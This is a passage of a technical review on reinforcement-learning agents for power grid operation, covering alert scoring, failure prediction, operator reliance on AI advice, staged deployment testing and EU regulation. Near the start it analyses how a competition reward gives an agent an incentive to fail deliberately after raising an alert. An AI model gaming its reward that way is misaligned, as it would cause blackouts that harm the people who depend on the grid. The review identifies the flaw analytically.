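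These values determine when an alert is worthwhile. If p is the probability that losing the line leads to a blackout within an hour, the expected reward is 3p − 1 with an alert and 1 − 11p without one. The two are equal when p is 1/7, so an agent should raise an alert if it estimates the risk at more than about 14%. Because the penalty for a blackout without warning is so large, many justified alerts will not be followed by a blackout.

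This reward has no attention budget and does not penalize alerts about lines that the opponent never attacks. It therefore suits a standing list of dangerous lines, similar to an N-1 check that takes the agent's abilities into account. An operator could use the list to prepare remedies before anything fails.

However, the reward creates a stronger incentive for deliberate failure than the 2021 score did. Once the opponent attacks a line that the agent has raised an alert about, a blackout scores +2 and survival scores −1. The agent also receives 1 point for finishing the episode and may gain more from later attacks, so failing doesn't always produce the higher total. The competition used its own scoring class for alerts, which may have had different values.

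An agent's alert score for a week could fall as low as −300, according to the scoring code from RTE (2023). Artelys took first place because of its alert score. An agent can also raise this score by surviving attacks without raising alerts, so the score measures more than the agent's ability to predict its own failures. But Artelys and the second team had almost equal operational scores, so better alerts probably explain most of Artelys's lead. Artelys doesn't report how many alerts its agent raised or how many failures it didn't warn about.

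The results also don't show whether alerts remain accurate when conditions change. In another part of the competition, Artelys's agent ran on a more realistic grid simulator. Its score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after retraining, but this score left out the alerts. An agent that fails more often in a new environment needs to raise more alerts there, and nobody measured whether this one did.

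The 2026 challenge doesn't fill the gap, because its score has only an operational part (80%) and a low-carbon part (20%).

### Predicting failure from the state of the grid

A separate program could also learn to predict when an agent will fail. Lehna and colleagues trained one on the failures they had collected in the 2022 competition environment and on examples in which the grid was under stress but survived at least another half hour. It classifies the grid's state as surviving or as 5, 15 or 25 minutes from failure.

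The best of five models, a combination of many decision trees, chose the right class 82% of the time. It distinguished survival from failure 87% of the time and did equally well on the competition's validation scenarios.

The model was best at predicting failures five minutes away, which would have been too late for a valid alarm in 2021. For states 25 minutes from failure, it predicted a 38% chance of survival on average. Lehna and colleagues explain that such states can closely resemble safe ones, since an attack can quickly bring down a grid that was operating safely.

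A model with 87% accuracy would also raise many false alarms in use, because half of the test examples came from failures, which are rare during operation. Suppose a week contains 200 stressed but safe steps and five steps shortly before a blackout. If the model is right 87% of the time in both groups, it raises about 26 false alarms and four correct ones, while the 2021 budget recovers only 10.5 units a week.

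The model's probabilities would need adjusting for the same reason. If it is well calibrated on data in which half the examples are failures, 90% of the states it rates at 90% will lead to failure. With only five dangerous steps for every 200 safe ones, the same rating corresponds to a risk of about 18%, and an operator who took the 90% literally would soon stop trusting the model.

Of the model's 30 most useful inputs, 16 measured how long a line had been overloaded. The identity of the agent running the grid ranked 17th, which fits the results for the passive and capable agents. An overload that causes a failure under one agent can be harmless under another, so a failure predictor probably needs retraining whenever the agent changes.

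Some failures may be easier to predict from how far generators can still reduce their output than from line loadings. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested their 2026 controller, some weeks ended with a physically impossible redispatch request. In those weeks, the generators could reduce their combined output by a median of only 79 MW in the next step, compared with 151 MW at the end of completed weeks. The highest line loading did not give a similar warning. The full controller had only seven such failures, so the figures are uncertain.

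The models for predicting survival about 3 to 17 hours ahead did little better than chance. A simpler check worked better over a short horizon. When a line is overloaded, the controller simulates its proposed action followed by 40 minutes without further action. If the grid would fail in that time, the controller searches for an action that keeps the grid running longer. It finished 706 of 764 weeks with this check and 688 without it.

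The team used the simulation only to choose actions, but it could also trigger an alarm if no alternative survives, and 40 minutes is close to the 2021 competition's ideal warning time. Such an alarm would miss failures caused by new line outages, because the simulation doesn't include them.

### Recognising unfamiliar situations

An agent may also need help because its training has not prepared it for the current situation. Researchers call the resulting uncertainty epistemic. More training data can reduce it, unlike uncertainty about chance events, such as which line lightning will strike.

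*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) uses an epistemic uncertainty score to decide when a learned agent should hand over control. The agent runs a distribution network, the lower-voltage grid that delivers power to consumers. The program calculates the score for each proposed action and compares it with a threshold set on data that the agent has not trained on. If the score is above the threshold, an optimiser chooses the action instead.

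An optimiser can take over far more often than a person can. If the threshold flags 5% of ordinary steps, a week of 2,016 steps would produce about 100 handovers, nearly ten times what the 2021 attention budget would allow. To stay within that budget, the threshold could flag only about 0.5% of steps, and would then miss more of the situations in which the agent needs help.

The optimiser plans for only one time step, so it can't prepare for later changes in demand or generation. Also, the threshold detects unfamiliar situations, which are not always the dangerous ones. An agent that had experienced the fatal line failure in the 2022 environment thousands of times could have very little epistemic uncertainty about it and still lose the grid every time.

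*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) concludes that such systems still need ways to measure uncertainty and reliability, so that they can be tested rigorously and people can trust them adequately. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation* reports that by September 2025, AI4REALNET, the European project behind the 2026 challenge, had developed graph neural networks for predicting failures and two methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty. It gives no accuracy figures.

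Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a margin around its new predictions. If 90% of predictions on held-out data underestimated line loading by no more than 0.06, the method would add 0.06 to a predicted loading of 0.93, giving an upper limit of 0.99. The real loading should stay within that limit about 90% of the time, provided new conditions resemble the held-out data. A new energy mix or an unfamiliar grid layout can make them differ, so the margin may be too small when an operator most needs a warning.

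## How do operators judge and use such tools?

An operator who accepts everything an agent proposes will also accept its mistakes, and one who ignores its warnings and proposals gains nothing from them. TenneT already has an AI-based tool in its control room. The operators who use it rate it highly, but nobody has yet tested whether they would reject its bad advice.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

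Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, and survival rates, N-1 checks and tests with faulty measurements help to measure it. If an agent loses the grid in eight weeks out of 24, operators' liking it doesn't make it more trustworthy. Trust is the operator's attitude towards the agent, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the operator does with the agent's advice. The 2021 competition "with trust" had no operators, so it could measure only trustworthiness.

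High trust doesn't guarantee sensible reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people may trust a system because it usually agrees with them, without checking what it proposes. They may also rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative. The paper adopts a definition from earlier research, in which appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and following only the correct advice.

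The most common measure is the accuracy of the final decisions, which was reported in 16 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. This accuracy can be high even when people rely on a tool poorly. Suppose an operator faces 100 cases of congestion and chooses a remedy in each before seeing a tool's advice. The operator's first choice is right in 80 cases, and the tool is right in 90. Both are right in 72 cases and both are wrong in two. That leaves 18 cases in which the tool could correct the operator, and eight in which the operator should overrule the tool.

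| How the operator uses the advice | Own mistakes corrected (of 18) | Bad advice overruled (of 8) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of it | 18 | 0 | 90 |
| Ignores all of it | 0 | 8 | 80 |
| Judges each case, with some errors | 12 | 6 | 90 |
| Judges every case correctly | 18 | 8 | 98 |

Researchers call the share of an operator's own mistakes that are corrected by following the tool's advice relative AI reliance, and the share of bad advice the operator overrules relative self-reliance. The operator who judges each case, with some errors, scores 67% on the first and 75% on the second. The operator who accepts everything also makes 90 right decisions but catches none of the tool's errors, so a TSO could not rely on this person as a safeguard against them.

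To calculate both shares, researchers need a tool that is sometimes wrong and a record of what the person would have done without it. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants made their own decision before seeing the advice. On a power grid, researchers also have to decide what counts as a right answer, since several remedies may clear the same overload at different costs.

### The hazards of supervising automation

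In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator then spends most of the time monitoring, which people do badly, and has to take over in the hardest situations with little practice. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, conclude from this that operators of automated systems need more skill than before and a lighter workload.

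Over-reliance affects trained professionals as well as novices. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI system had given it. Telling people to be sceptical doesn't seem to help. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes an experiment in which Peters and Scharlau gave people advice on classifying images and deliberately made it worse over time. Warning participants to distrust the advice tended to lower their performance.

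Some grid operators may instead rely on AI tools too little. The CORDIS description of a European research project attributes the limited use of AI in power systems to planners' and operators' reluctance to adopt methods they can't fully understand or trust. That reluctance is a problem only if the methods work, and it is good judgement when an agent can't keep a large grid running for a week.

Operators can also lose situation awareness, which human-factors researchers usually divide into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The Swiss operators in 2003 lacked the third, since they knew a line was overloaded but not how soon it would fail. An operator who has been approving an agent's actions for hours may lack all three. The grid may also look unfamiliar by then, since the agents Lehna and colleagues studied had often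 rearranged five or six substations before they failed.

Skills may also fade. Bainbridge, quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), worried that automated systems were relying on the skills of people who had once done the work by hand, skills "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats with caution. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. But the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients in the two periods differed, and secondary measures of detection did not fall significantly. The drop is consistent with fading skill but doesn't establish it, and there is no comparable study of grid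 operators.

Alarm fatigue is a problem even without AI. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from a US national laboratory, gives a figure of 1,000 alarms an hour for an alarm flood. In *Australian Research in Power Systems Transition (AR-PST) Topic 3 Stage 5*, Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking glasses to follow two operators of Australia's electricity system through training scenarios. Each worked with seven screens, and one operator took two and a half minutes to investigate an alarm, moving between the alarm list, a grid diagram, market data and the control system. At that pace, an operator could investigate 24 of the 1,000 alarms that would arrive in an hour of such a flood.

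When many alarms go off at once, most need no separate investigation, but the operator has to work out which ones do. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports that this is harder when operators rotate between workstations. It suggests using the same terms everywhere and linking each alarm to a help file. An agent's warnings would add to these alarms, which is why the 2021 competition counted every alarm against the agent that raised it.

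### An assistant for the control room

Marot and colleagues at RTE proposed an assistant designed with these hazards in mind. They rejected a fully autonomous grid because they believed that, for now, only people could take responsibility for such a critical system and account for their decisions. The assistant would help with some of an operator's tasks, while the operator remained in charge of all of them.

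The proposed interface, called hypervision, would replace many separate alarm displays with a single list of tasks. Each task would show the problem, its priority, the time left to solve it, related events, and possible actions with their expected effects. Operators could reorder the tasks, add their own, and share them with colleagues.

One of their examples shows why the time left to decide matters. At 7:00, forecasts show a fault around 8:30 could cause trouble in one area, and a different fault around 9:00 could overload lines in another. The 8:30 problem has only one remedy, which takes so long to prepare that the operator must decide within a couple of minutes. The 9:00 problem has three remedies that would still work after the fault. By 8:00, a new forecast shows that the 9:00 problem has disappeared, so waiting was the best choice. A display that ranked the two problems only by predicted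 overload could have directed the operator's attention to the wrong one.

The assistant could ask what the operator's goal is, and the operator could correct the assistant, for example by entering that a line is under maintenance. After each action, the assistant would report what happened on the grid. Operators often lack this feedback, and Marot and colleagues expect it to speed up learning. They also want operators to keep solving problems by hand and to train regularly.

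They recommend starting with routine, time-consuming tasks, where operators can get used to the assistant at little risk. This is sensible for a first deployment, but success on routine tasks is weak evidence that the assistant will perform well in an emergency. An operator who has seen hundreds of good routine proposals may also be less likely to check one made in an emergency.

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-Abadi and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways of dividing the work.

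| Mode | What the AI does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Gathers and combines information, and may propose actions | Makes every decision and carries it out |
| Teaming | Observes, decides and acts, and exchanges information with the operator | Does the same, in parallel with the AI |
| Full automation | Carries out simple, easily understood functions without help | Chooses which functions to use, and takes over after a fault |

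Leyli-Abadi and colleagues argue that the right mode depends on the situation and on what people and machines can do. Bainbridge's problem is most serious under full automation, because operators should rarely need to intervene, but after a fault they must be able to control the system in fine detail, using skills they have hardly practised.

An agent that does well on its own in L2RPN won't necessarily be a good assistant to an operator. To help an operator, Baidu's 2020 agent would have had to present its 20-action sequence so that the operator could check and carry out each step in time.

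### TenneT's GridOptions study

TenneT uses GridOptions in its Dutch control room. It was one of the first AI-based decision-support tools that any TSO deployed in a control room. It proposes switching plans to prevent congestion up to 24 hours ahead. Operators make all the decisions and carry them out.

The tool uses multi-objective optimisation, not reinforcement learning, to search for plans that offer different trade-offs between grid security and simplicity. It also uses quality-diversity optimisation to find plans that differ in kind. Suppose a line is forecast to reach 115% of its limit at six in the evening. One plan might bring the line down to 98% by changing a single substation, and another to 85% by changing three. The tool might also keep a plan that uses a different substation, even if that plan is no better, in case the operator knows of a reason to avoid the others.

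In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) studied the tool with all eight of its users, senior operators at TenneT. The study had two waves, and each session took place in the control room with one operator.

1. All eight operators filled in a questionnaire about trust and acceptance. They then worked through 11 small tasks designed for the tool, the last of which involved its substation diagrams. For each task, the researchers recorded whether the operator succeeded alone, succeeded with help or failed.
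2. Three of the eight returned for a few broader tasks, which they carried out as they liked while the researchers recorded them. They then rated their workload and the tool's usability on two standard questionnaires. The researchers chose two of them for their excellent results in the first wave, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings, and one with weaker results as a check.

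In the recordings, all three operators followed nearly the same sequence. They opened the forecast for the next day, found the hours with congestion and checked which lines were overloaded. They then added the tool's proposed plans to the table, compared them, examined one in detail and opened a substation diagram to see exactly what to switch. Sometimes they skipped the diagram because they already knew the switching actions.

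| Measure | Score (0–100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Match with the designers' expected sequence | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

No operator failed a task. Four completed all 11 without help, two had a question about the substation diagrams at the end, and the other two needed help more often. The lowest of the positive usability ratings was for how well the tool was integrated, which fits Leyli-Abadi and colleagues' description of it as a standalone program with a simple interface.

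The trust score reflects mixed answers. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on AI, but positive about its potential to support their work. They differed in how much transparency they needed.

These are good results for a new tool, and studies rarely include every user in the real workplace. But the task success score measures whether operators could navigate the program, not whether they chose good plans. The workload score of 0, the lowest possible, comes from three people in a calm session, two of them picked because they already used the tool well, so it can't be used to estimate workload on a busy evening shift.

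The study also can't show whether operators rely on the tool appropriately. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that it included no situation in which the tool gave a less ideal solution, so the operators had no bad advice to overrule. Without the eight cases in the earlier example where the operator should overrule the tool, an operator who accepted everything would look as good as one who judged every case correctly.

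The operators also didn't first choose a remedy without the tool, so the study can't show how often its advice improved on their own judgement. The study included no stressful situation, and Viebahn and colleagues note that results might differ under high workload. They also leave open whether people who start with little trust in the tool would come to trust it more by using it. The operators made few mistakes, so the study provides hardly any evidence about how well they would recover from one.

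Viebahn and colleagues argue that offering several plans, with evidence for and against each, reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. They give this as a reason for the design, but the study did not test it.

### Planning with the tool

Information in GridOptions flows only from the tool to the operator. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, explored how an operator and a tool could work out plans together. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, senior and regional operators described their reasoning aloud while they worked. Their decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. As an expected problem gets closer, the forecast improves but there is less time to respond. Koster and colleagues therefore designed a different form of teamwork for each timeframe.

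| Timeframe | Uncertainty | Goal | Operator's part | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | Low | One plan that restores safe operation | Limits the search and carries out the plan | Optimises quickly |
| Later the same day | Medium | A set of plans to use in stages | Sets priorities and compares plans | Optimises within the operator's conditions |
| The day before | High | Groups of plans for different forecasts | Looks for patterns of congestion | Optimises for several possible forecasts |

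In the example for later the same day, the operator notices that one substation layout appears in most of the effective plans. The operator keeps that layout and has the program improve the rest of the grid, then does the same with a second substation. This produces a plan in stages, and the operator can carry out as many as the congestion requires. The program keeps testing the plan against new forecasts and alerts the operator if the plan stops working.

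This gives operators more to do than accept or reject a proposal, so it might help them stay aware of the grid and keep their skills. Comparing options is also supposed to protect against over-reliance, but operators working in real time have only a few minutes, and they have the least time in an emergency. In the example, the operator restricts the search to one region and to less than five minutes, then picks a plan from the results.

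Koster and colleagues also designed a prototype interface, with a timeline of expected congestion over the next 48 hours, the operator's saved plans below it, and a record of each request to the optimiser. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, the thesis behind the study, Koster (2025) explains that a single interface might help because TenneT's operators must search through many separate systems when a forecast turns out wrong, and sometimes run out of time and settle for a worse remedy. The design study did not measure whether the prototype leads to better decisions.

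### Experiments with grid operators

The closest thing to a direct test of AI advice is a small American experiment reported in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). It tested an early prototype called ACAT, in which a neural network recommends actions to keep the grid within its limits after a possible failure. In a simulated control room at PNNL, one participant solved each scenario with ACAT and again without it on a different day, taking about ten minutes each time. The participant was a research engineer with experience of real-time control rooms, and the pandemic had made operators hard to recruit.

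ACAT produced no measurable improvement. The participant was slightly faster without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Heart-rate measurements suggested that mental effort increased a little earlier with ACAT. The participant often ignored its recommendations and generally trusted the operating procedures more.

Some of the reasons were practical. ACAT identified parts of the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, so they had to translate every recommendation. ACAT also tended to recommend actions that did not follow normal procedures. Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that making ACAT more transparent might not be enough to build trust, and that its performance should improve too.

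The result can't be generalised from a single participant. Wenskovitch and colleagues also don't report how often the disregarded recommendations would have worked, so we can't tell whether the participant relied on ACAT appropriately or too little. The low trust ratings fit both explanations.

Work with operators in 2025 and 2026 has mostly examined how they use their existing tools. In Goodwin and colleagues' eye-tracking study, for example, two operators watching the same three minutes of a scenario looked at different applications at different times. A program that highlights the "right" screen would therefore have to suit more than one way of working. Fallon reports that, during simulation-based training for operators from four utilities, the trainer assessed their situation awareness by asking questions such as what had changed and what they expected next. The operators described the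 situation and went straight on to plan a response.

PNNL's next training course will also record which displays operators open after an event and compare them with an ideal sequence. One measure divides the number of correct displays opened by the total of correct, unnecessary and missed ones. Suppose the ideal sequence is the alarm list, the grid diagram, generation and voltage, and an operator opens the grid diagram, the alarm list, generation, market prices and the weather. Three displays are correct, two are unnecessary and one is missing, so the score is 3/6, or 50%. A second measure, which checks the order, gives 67% because two of the three correct displays are in the right order relative to each other.

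Researchers could use these measures to test whether operators stop checking the grid for themselves once an agent starts advising them. The planned course trains critical thinking but doesn't test for this change. AI4REALNET has also defined ways to assess workload and trust, but CORDIS lists no results with operators up to September 2025. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared grid operators' decisions with and without AI advice, including advice that was wrong.

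### Do explanations or options improve decisions?

Without such an experiment, most of the evidence comes from other fields. In Raees and Papangelis's review, the measures that improved reliance mostly made people think for themselves. One is cognitive forcing, such as requiring a person to decide before seeing the advice. Getting a second opinion also helped. Explanations had mixed results. Presenting the reasoning as a deduction helped, but explaining advice through similar examples or the most important inputs had no clear effect, and some experiments found that explanations increased over-reliance. Showing how uncertain the AI was also had no clear effect.

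These results may not apply in a control room, because 20 of the 22 experiments tested people without expertise in the task. Operators know their grid and face serious consequences if they are wrong, so they might examine an explanation more carefully. But they might also be too busy to read it. The review found that people without expertise rely more on AI as tasks get harder, which could become a problem for operators if their skills fade.

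In *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026) argue that people usually don't understand an AI's proposals for complex problems and don't engage with its explanations. They compare such an AI to a teacher who gives students the answer to a maths problem. They would prefer an AI that asks operators to predict what the grid will do and then shows them where the prediction went wrong, or lets them try out a decision in simulation. This might help operators keep their skills, but the argument is conceptual, and the evaluation studies are still to come.

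Training could also teach operators where a particular tool fails. Fallon describes a course in which people sort and compare examples that a model classified correctly and incorrectly. This gives them something to look for, which a general warning to be sceptical does not. Fallon's presentation gives no results for the course.

Even less evidence supports offering operators a choice of options. TenneT's operators were comfortable with GridOptions, but the study did not compare it with a version that gives a single recommendation, so it can't show that having a choice made the tool more acceptable or improved decisions. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) applies the same idea to learned agents. Operators could choose from a set of policies with different trade-offs, for example between line loading and the number of switching actions. The tests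 used a simulated grid with only five buses.

There is still a good argument for giving operators options, because an operator who has to compare three plans must think about what each would do to the grid, and may know something the program doesn't, such as that a circuit breaker has been unreliable. This resembles the measures that worked in other fields. But a second opinion is most useful when it is independent, and plans from one optimiser all depend on the same forecast and grid model. If the model has the wrong thermal limit for a line, an operator can compare all the plans carefully and still choose one that overloads it.

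## What must be shown before an agent enters a control room?

Operators may not notice an error in a tool's grid model, so someone has to check the model before the tool goes into service. Success in L2RPN doesn't rule out such errors, because agents are usually trained and tested in the same simulator. No TSO appears to have let an RL-trained agent switch a real grid.

### From the benchmark to a real grid

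The largest L2RPN grid has 118 substations, while RTE's network in France has 2,880, about 24 times as many. An agent wouldn't have to run the whole network, and a regional control area with a few hundred substations is closer in size to the benchmarks. But power flows in one region depend on switching in neighboring regions, and the best RL agents still struggle with 118 substations when they can only use topology actions.

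Safety checks also take longer on larger networks. With a list of 10,000 possible failures, like MISO's, a shield that enforces N-1 security would need about 200,000 power flow calculations to check 20 proposals. TSOs can struggle to finish even their existing checks in time. LF Energy (2026) reports that some of TenneT's security calculations took longer than the time available. TenneT then built ReFlow, a platform that runs many of these calculations in parallel and is at least ten times faster.

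Switching takes more steps on a real grid than in Grid2Op, where splitting the two plants' substation in the earlier example is a single action that takes effect at once. In a typical substation with two busbars, a circuit breaker called a coupler joins the busbars, and each line or generator has a separate switch to each busbar. These switches can't safely interrupt a large current, so operators first close the coupler. They then connect the second plant to busbar 2 and disconnect it from busbar 1, do the same for the second line, and finally open the coupler. These six operations must be done in order, and if a switch sticks halfway through, the substation is left in a layout that the agent may never have simulated.

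Real measurements are also incomplete and sometimes contradictory. TSOs use a state estimator, a program that looks for the voltages and flows that best fit all the measurements. Suppose the control system shows the coupler as open when it is closed. The model then predicts 150 MW on each line, but the meters show 200 MW and 100 MW. The state estimator can flag the mismatch because it has more measurements than it needs. In a part of the grid with few meters, the error could go unnoticed, and a shield would approve actions based on the wrong layout.

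The benchmarks use mostly synthetic demand and generation data, so an agent may learn behavior that works better in generated scenarios than on a real grid. Artelys's agent scored lower on a more realistic simulator, even after retraining, and that test did not include faulty meters or stuck switches.

One of AI4REALNET's two electricity use cases is transferring an AI assistant to a real grid. According to Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, the assistant has to cope with real-world conditions and alert the operator when limited data prevent it from acting fully autonomously.

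### Testing in stages

A cautious TSO would take an agent through four stages: offline replay, shadow mode, advice to operators, and limited automation. Test centres can help before an agent reaches the TSO. Enlit's *How AI can be a trusted ally in Europe’s energy transition* describes four European sites that will test AI applications against set performance and compliance criteria before real-world use. One of them focuses on congestion management in the control room.

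In **offline replay**, the TSO runs the agent on recorded grid conditions. It can repeat the worst days in its archive, corrupt measurements on purpose, and simulate the loss of every line, all without risk. But the records already include the operators' remedies. If operators split a substation at 17:30 to prevent an overload at 18:00, the record for 18:00 shows no overload. The testers have to undo the operators' action and recalculate the flows, so the result depends on the grid model again.

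Testers also need to agree on how to measure performance. *A Test and Validation Framework for Grid Data Analytics* (Kok, van den Brom and colleagues, 2026) proposes a uniform framework for testing such software and applies it to congestion forecasting. One aim is to help suppliers and users communicate. Without a common method, a supplier could report the share of congested hours its program predicted but leave out how many of its warnings were false.

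In **shadow mode**, the agent receives live data, but nobody acts on its advice. This tests for problems that may not show up in archived data, such as late or missing measurements, calculations that take too long, or proposals to switch equipment that a maintenance crew is working on. The TSO can also count how many alarms the agent would have raised in a shift.

However, the agent's decisions never affect the grid it sees next. At every step, it starts from a grid that experienced operators have kept in good order. An agent that tends to fail after moving the grid far from its original layout, like those Lehna and colleagues studied, could therefore give sensible advice for a year. The TSO could apply the agent's decisions to a simulated copy of the grid that receives live demand and generation data. The copy would gradually become less like the real grid, but it would test sequences of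 decisions as well as single ones.

**Advice to operators** shows how people use the agent, including whether they reject its mistakes. A TSO can't deliberately give bad advice about a live grid, so their response to mistakes should be tested in a training simulator. A good record at this stage is not enough to justify automation. If operators reject three dangerous proposals out of 1,000, the grid stays safe and the record looks excellent, but the same agent acting alone would have carried out all three.

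**Limited automation** gives the first direct evidence of what happens when the agent acts. The TSO could begin with a few reversible actions at one substation, and allow each one only if the grid is N-1 secure beforehand and would remain so afterwards. Success would support wider use of those actions in similar conditions. It would be weak evidence of how the agent would perform in a storm, because the conditions for automation would probably not hold then and the operators would have taken over.

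### Why a clean record proves little

Large blackouts are so rare that a TSO can't wait for enough of them to measure an agent's failure rate. Suppose an agent has a probability p of losing the grid in any one week. The chance that it gets through n independent weeks without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

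p ≈ 3/n

An agent that finished all 208 test weeks of the 2026 challenge would have an upper bound on its failure rate of 3/208, or about 1.4% a week. At that rate, the chance of at least one blackout in a year is just over 50%. So even if the test weeks were a fair sample of real ones, a perfect result would not rule out a blackout about every other year.

The bound also applies to years. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes fewer than one blackout in 20 years, a TSO would need to test it for 60 years without a blackout. If one blackout occurred during the test, the bound would become 4.74/n, and the test would have to last about 95 years.

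At the speed given earlier for Grid2Op's 118-substation grid, a laptop can do the grid calculations for 60 simulated years in about an hour and a half, not counting the agent's decision time. Making the simulated weeks representative is harder, and even a million weeks without voltage problems provide no evidence about an overvoltage cascade.

The weeks also have to be independent. If the 208 test weeks were 52 different weeks, each run four times with nearly the same result, the effective sample size would be closer to 52 and the bound closer to 6%. On a real grid, one mild winter can produce many weeks that are easy for the same reason. Some of the earlier evidence also stops applying each time the TSO retrains the agent or builds a new line.

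For now the problem is simpler, because agents fail often enough for us to count the failures. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller lost the grid in 19 of the 208 weeks, which is enough to show, without the 3/n formula, that it isn't ready to work alone.

Better agents will need tests that look for the conditions that lead to blackouts, which are more common than blackouts themselves. Suppose that, under an agent's control, the grid spends 1% of the time in a state where losing a certain line would cause a blackout, and that this line fails twice a year. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of blackouts is

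0.01 × 2 = 0.02 a year

or one every 50 years. The TSO can estimate the 1% by simulating the loss of the line throughout a replay, and it already has records of how often lines fail.

The two are often related, though, because storms can both disconnect lines and cause unusual flows. If the grid is in the dangerous state 10% of the time during the storms that disconnect the line, the estimate becomes one blackout every five years. The calculation also covers only dangers the model includes. It is still far more informative than a few quiet years, because it shows the TSO which line to worry about.

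### AI4REALNET's evaluation protocol

AI4REALNET has developed the most extensive test plan in this field. According to CORDIS, it has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios covering power grids, railways and air traffic control. The indicators measure technical performance and scalability, robustness and safety, and the balance between people and AI. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the testing into two validation campaigns.

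Two earlier studies from the project give examples of such indicators. Tjhay and colleagues' tests measured changed decisions and recovery time, and the GridOptions study measured task success, workload and usability. The protocol similarly uses programs that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and it assesses operators' workload, trust and experience through an interface called InteractiveAI.

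The project has published few results from this protocol. CORDIS's summary of the work up to September 2025 describes the methods and mentions that an agent trained by imitation outperformed deep RL baselines, but it gives no figures from the validation campaigns. The project runs until March 2027, so it may still publish them.

If a TSO averaged the 62 indicators, excellent usability could make up for a grid that is not N-1 secure. A safer method would be to set a minimum for each safety indicator and use the other indicators only to compare agents that meet all of these minimums. CORDIS's summary doesn't include any pass marks.

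### AINETUS

The project has also released its software as an open-source assistant called AINETUS. LF Energy announced in June 2026 that it had accepted AINETUS as a project. RTE and TenneT are among the contributors, along with universities and research institutes. Bessa, in *AINETUS*, a presentation to the foundation's technical advisory council, lists the main components:

- several RL agents, including one that divides the grid into smaller learning problems and one designed for safe RL
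- alarm functions that predict when an agent will fail and estimate how uncertain its predictions are
- a neural network that estimates line flows faster than an ordinary power flow solver
- the InteractiveAI interface, which shows the grid, warnings and suggested actions
- Grid2Op, for training and testing the agents.

The neural network for line flows is trained to reduce the difference between the power entering and leaving each junction, so it doesn't need solved examples. It is useful for comparing many actions quickly, but its flows are estimates, so a shield that relied on them would need an extra margin or a final check with an ordinary solver.

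AINETUS is built to advise operators, first on relieving congestion through topology actions and redispatch. LF Energy's *AINETUS* lists voltage control, dynamic security assessment and smart alarm management as future uses. The current focus on congestion wouldn't address an event like the Iberian blackout, for which voltage control and dynamic security assessment matter most.

The same page suggests that TSOs validate agents in Grid2Op before operational deployment. That is a reasonable first test, but it can't replace replay and shadow mode on the TSO's own data. According to Bessa's presentation, the team planned to integrate the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. This would show that the components work together, an earlier step than giving the software live data or showing its advice to operators.

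AINETUS is at LF Energy's "sandbox" stage. To reach the "early adoption" stage, a project needs at least two independent organisations using it in production. LF Energy acknowledges that a wide gap remains between what AI can offer and what operators can rely on. It attributes this partly to recommendations that operators can't easily evaluate and research software that doesn't fit into control-room systems.

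### When the AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act places its main safety requirements on "high-risk" systems. In electricity supply, these are systems intended as safety components in managing and operating the supply. Whether a grid agent counts as one depends on what it does, and the rules are somewhat open to interpretation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarified the definition. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The regulation excludes pure performance optimisation from the first test, so a supplier could argue that an agent for congestion management passes outside it by only making the grid more efficient. The second test is harder to avoid if the agent can switch lines by itself, because a bad action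 could black out hospitals.

Draft guidelines from the European Commission, published in May 2026, apply a narrow test for safety components. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the organisation using it must have been designated a "critical entity" under a separate directive. That designation seems likely for a national TSO.

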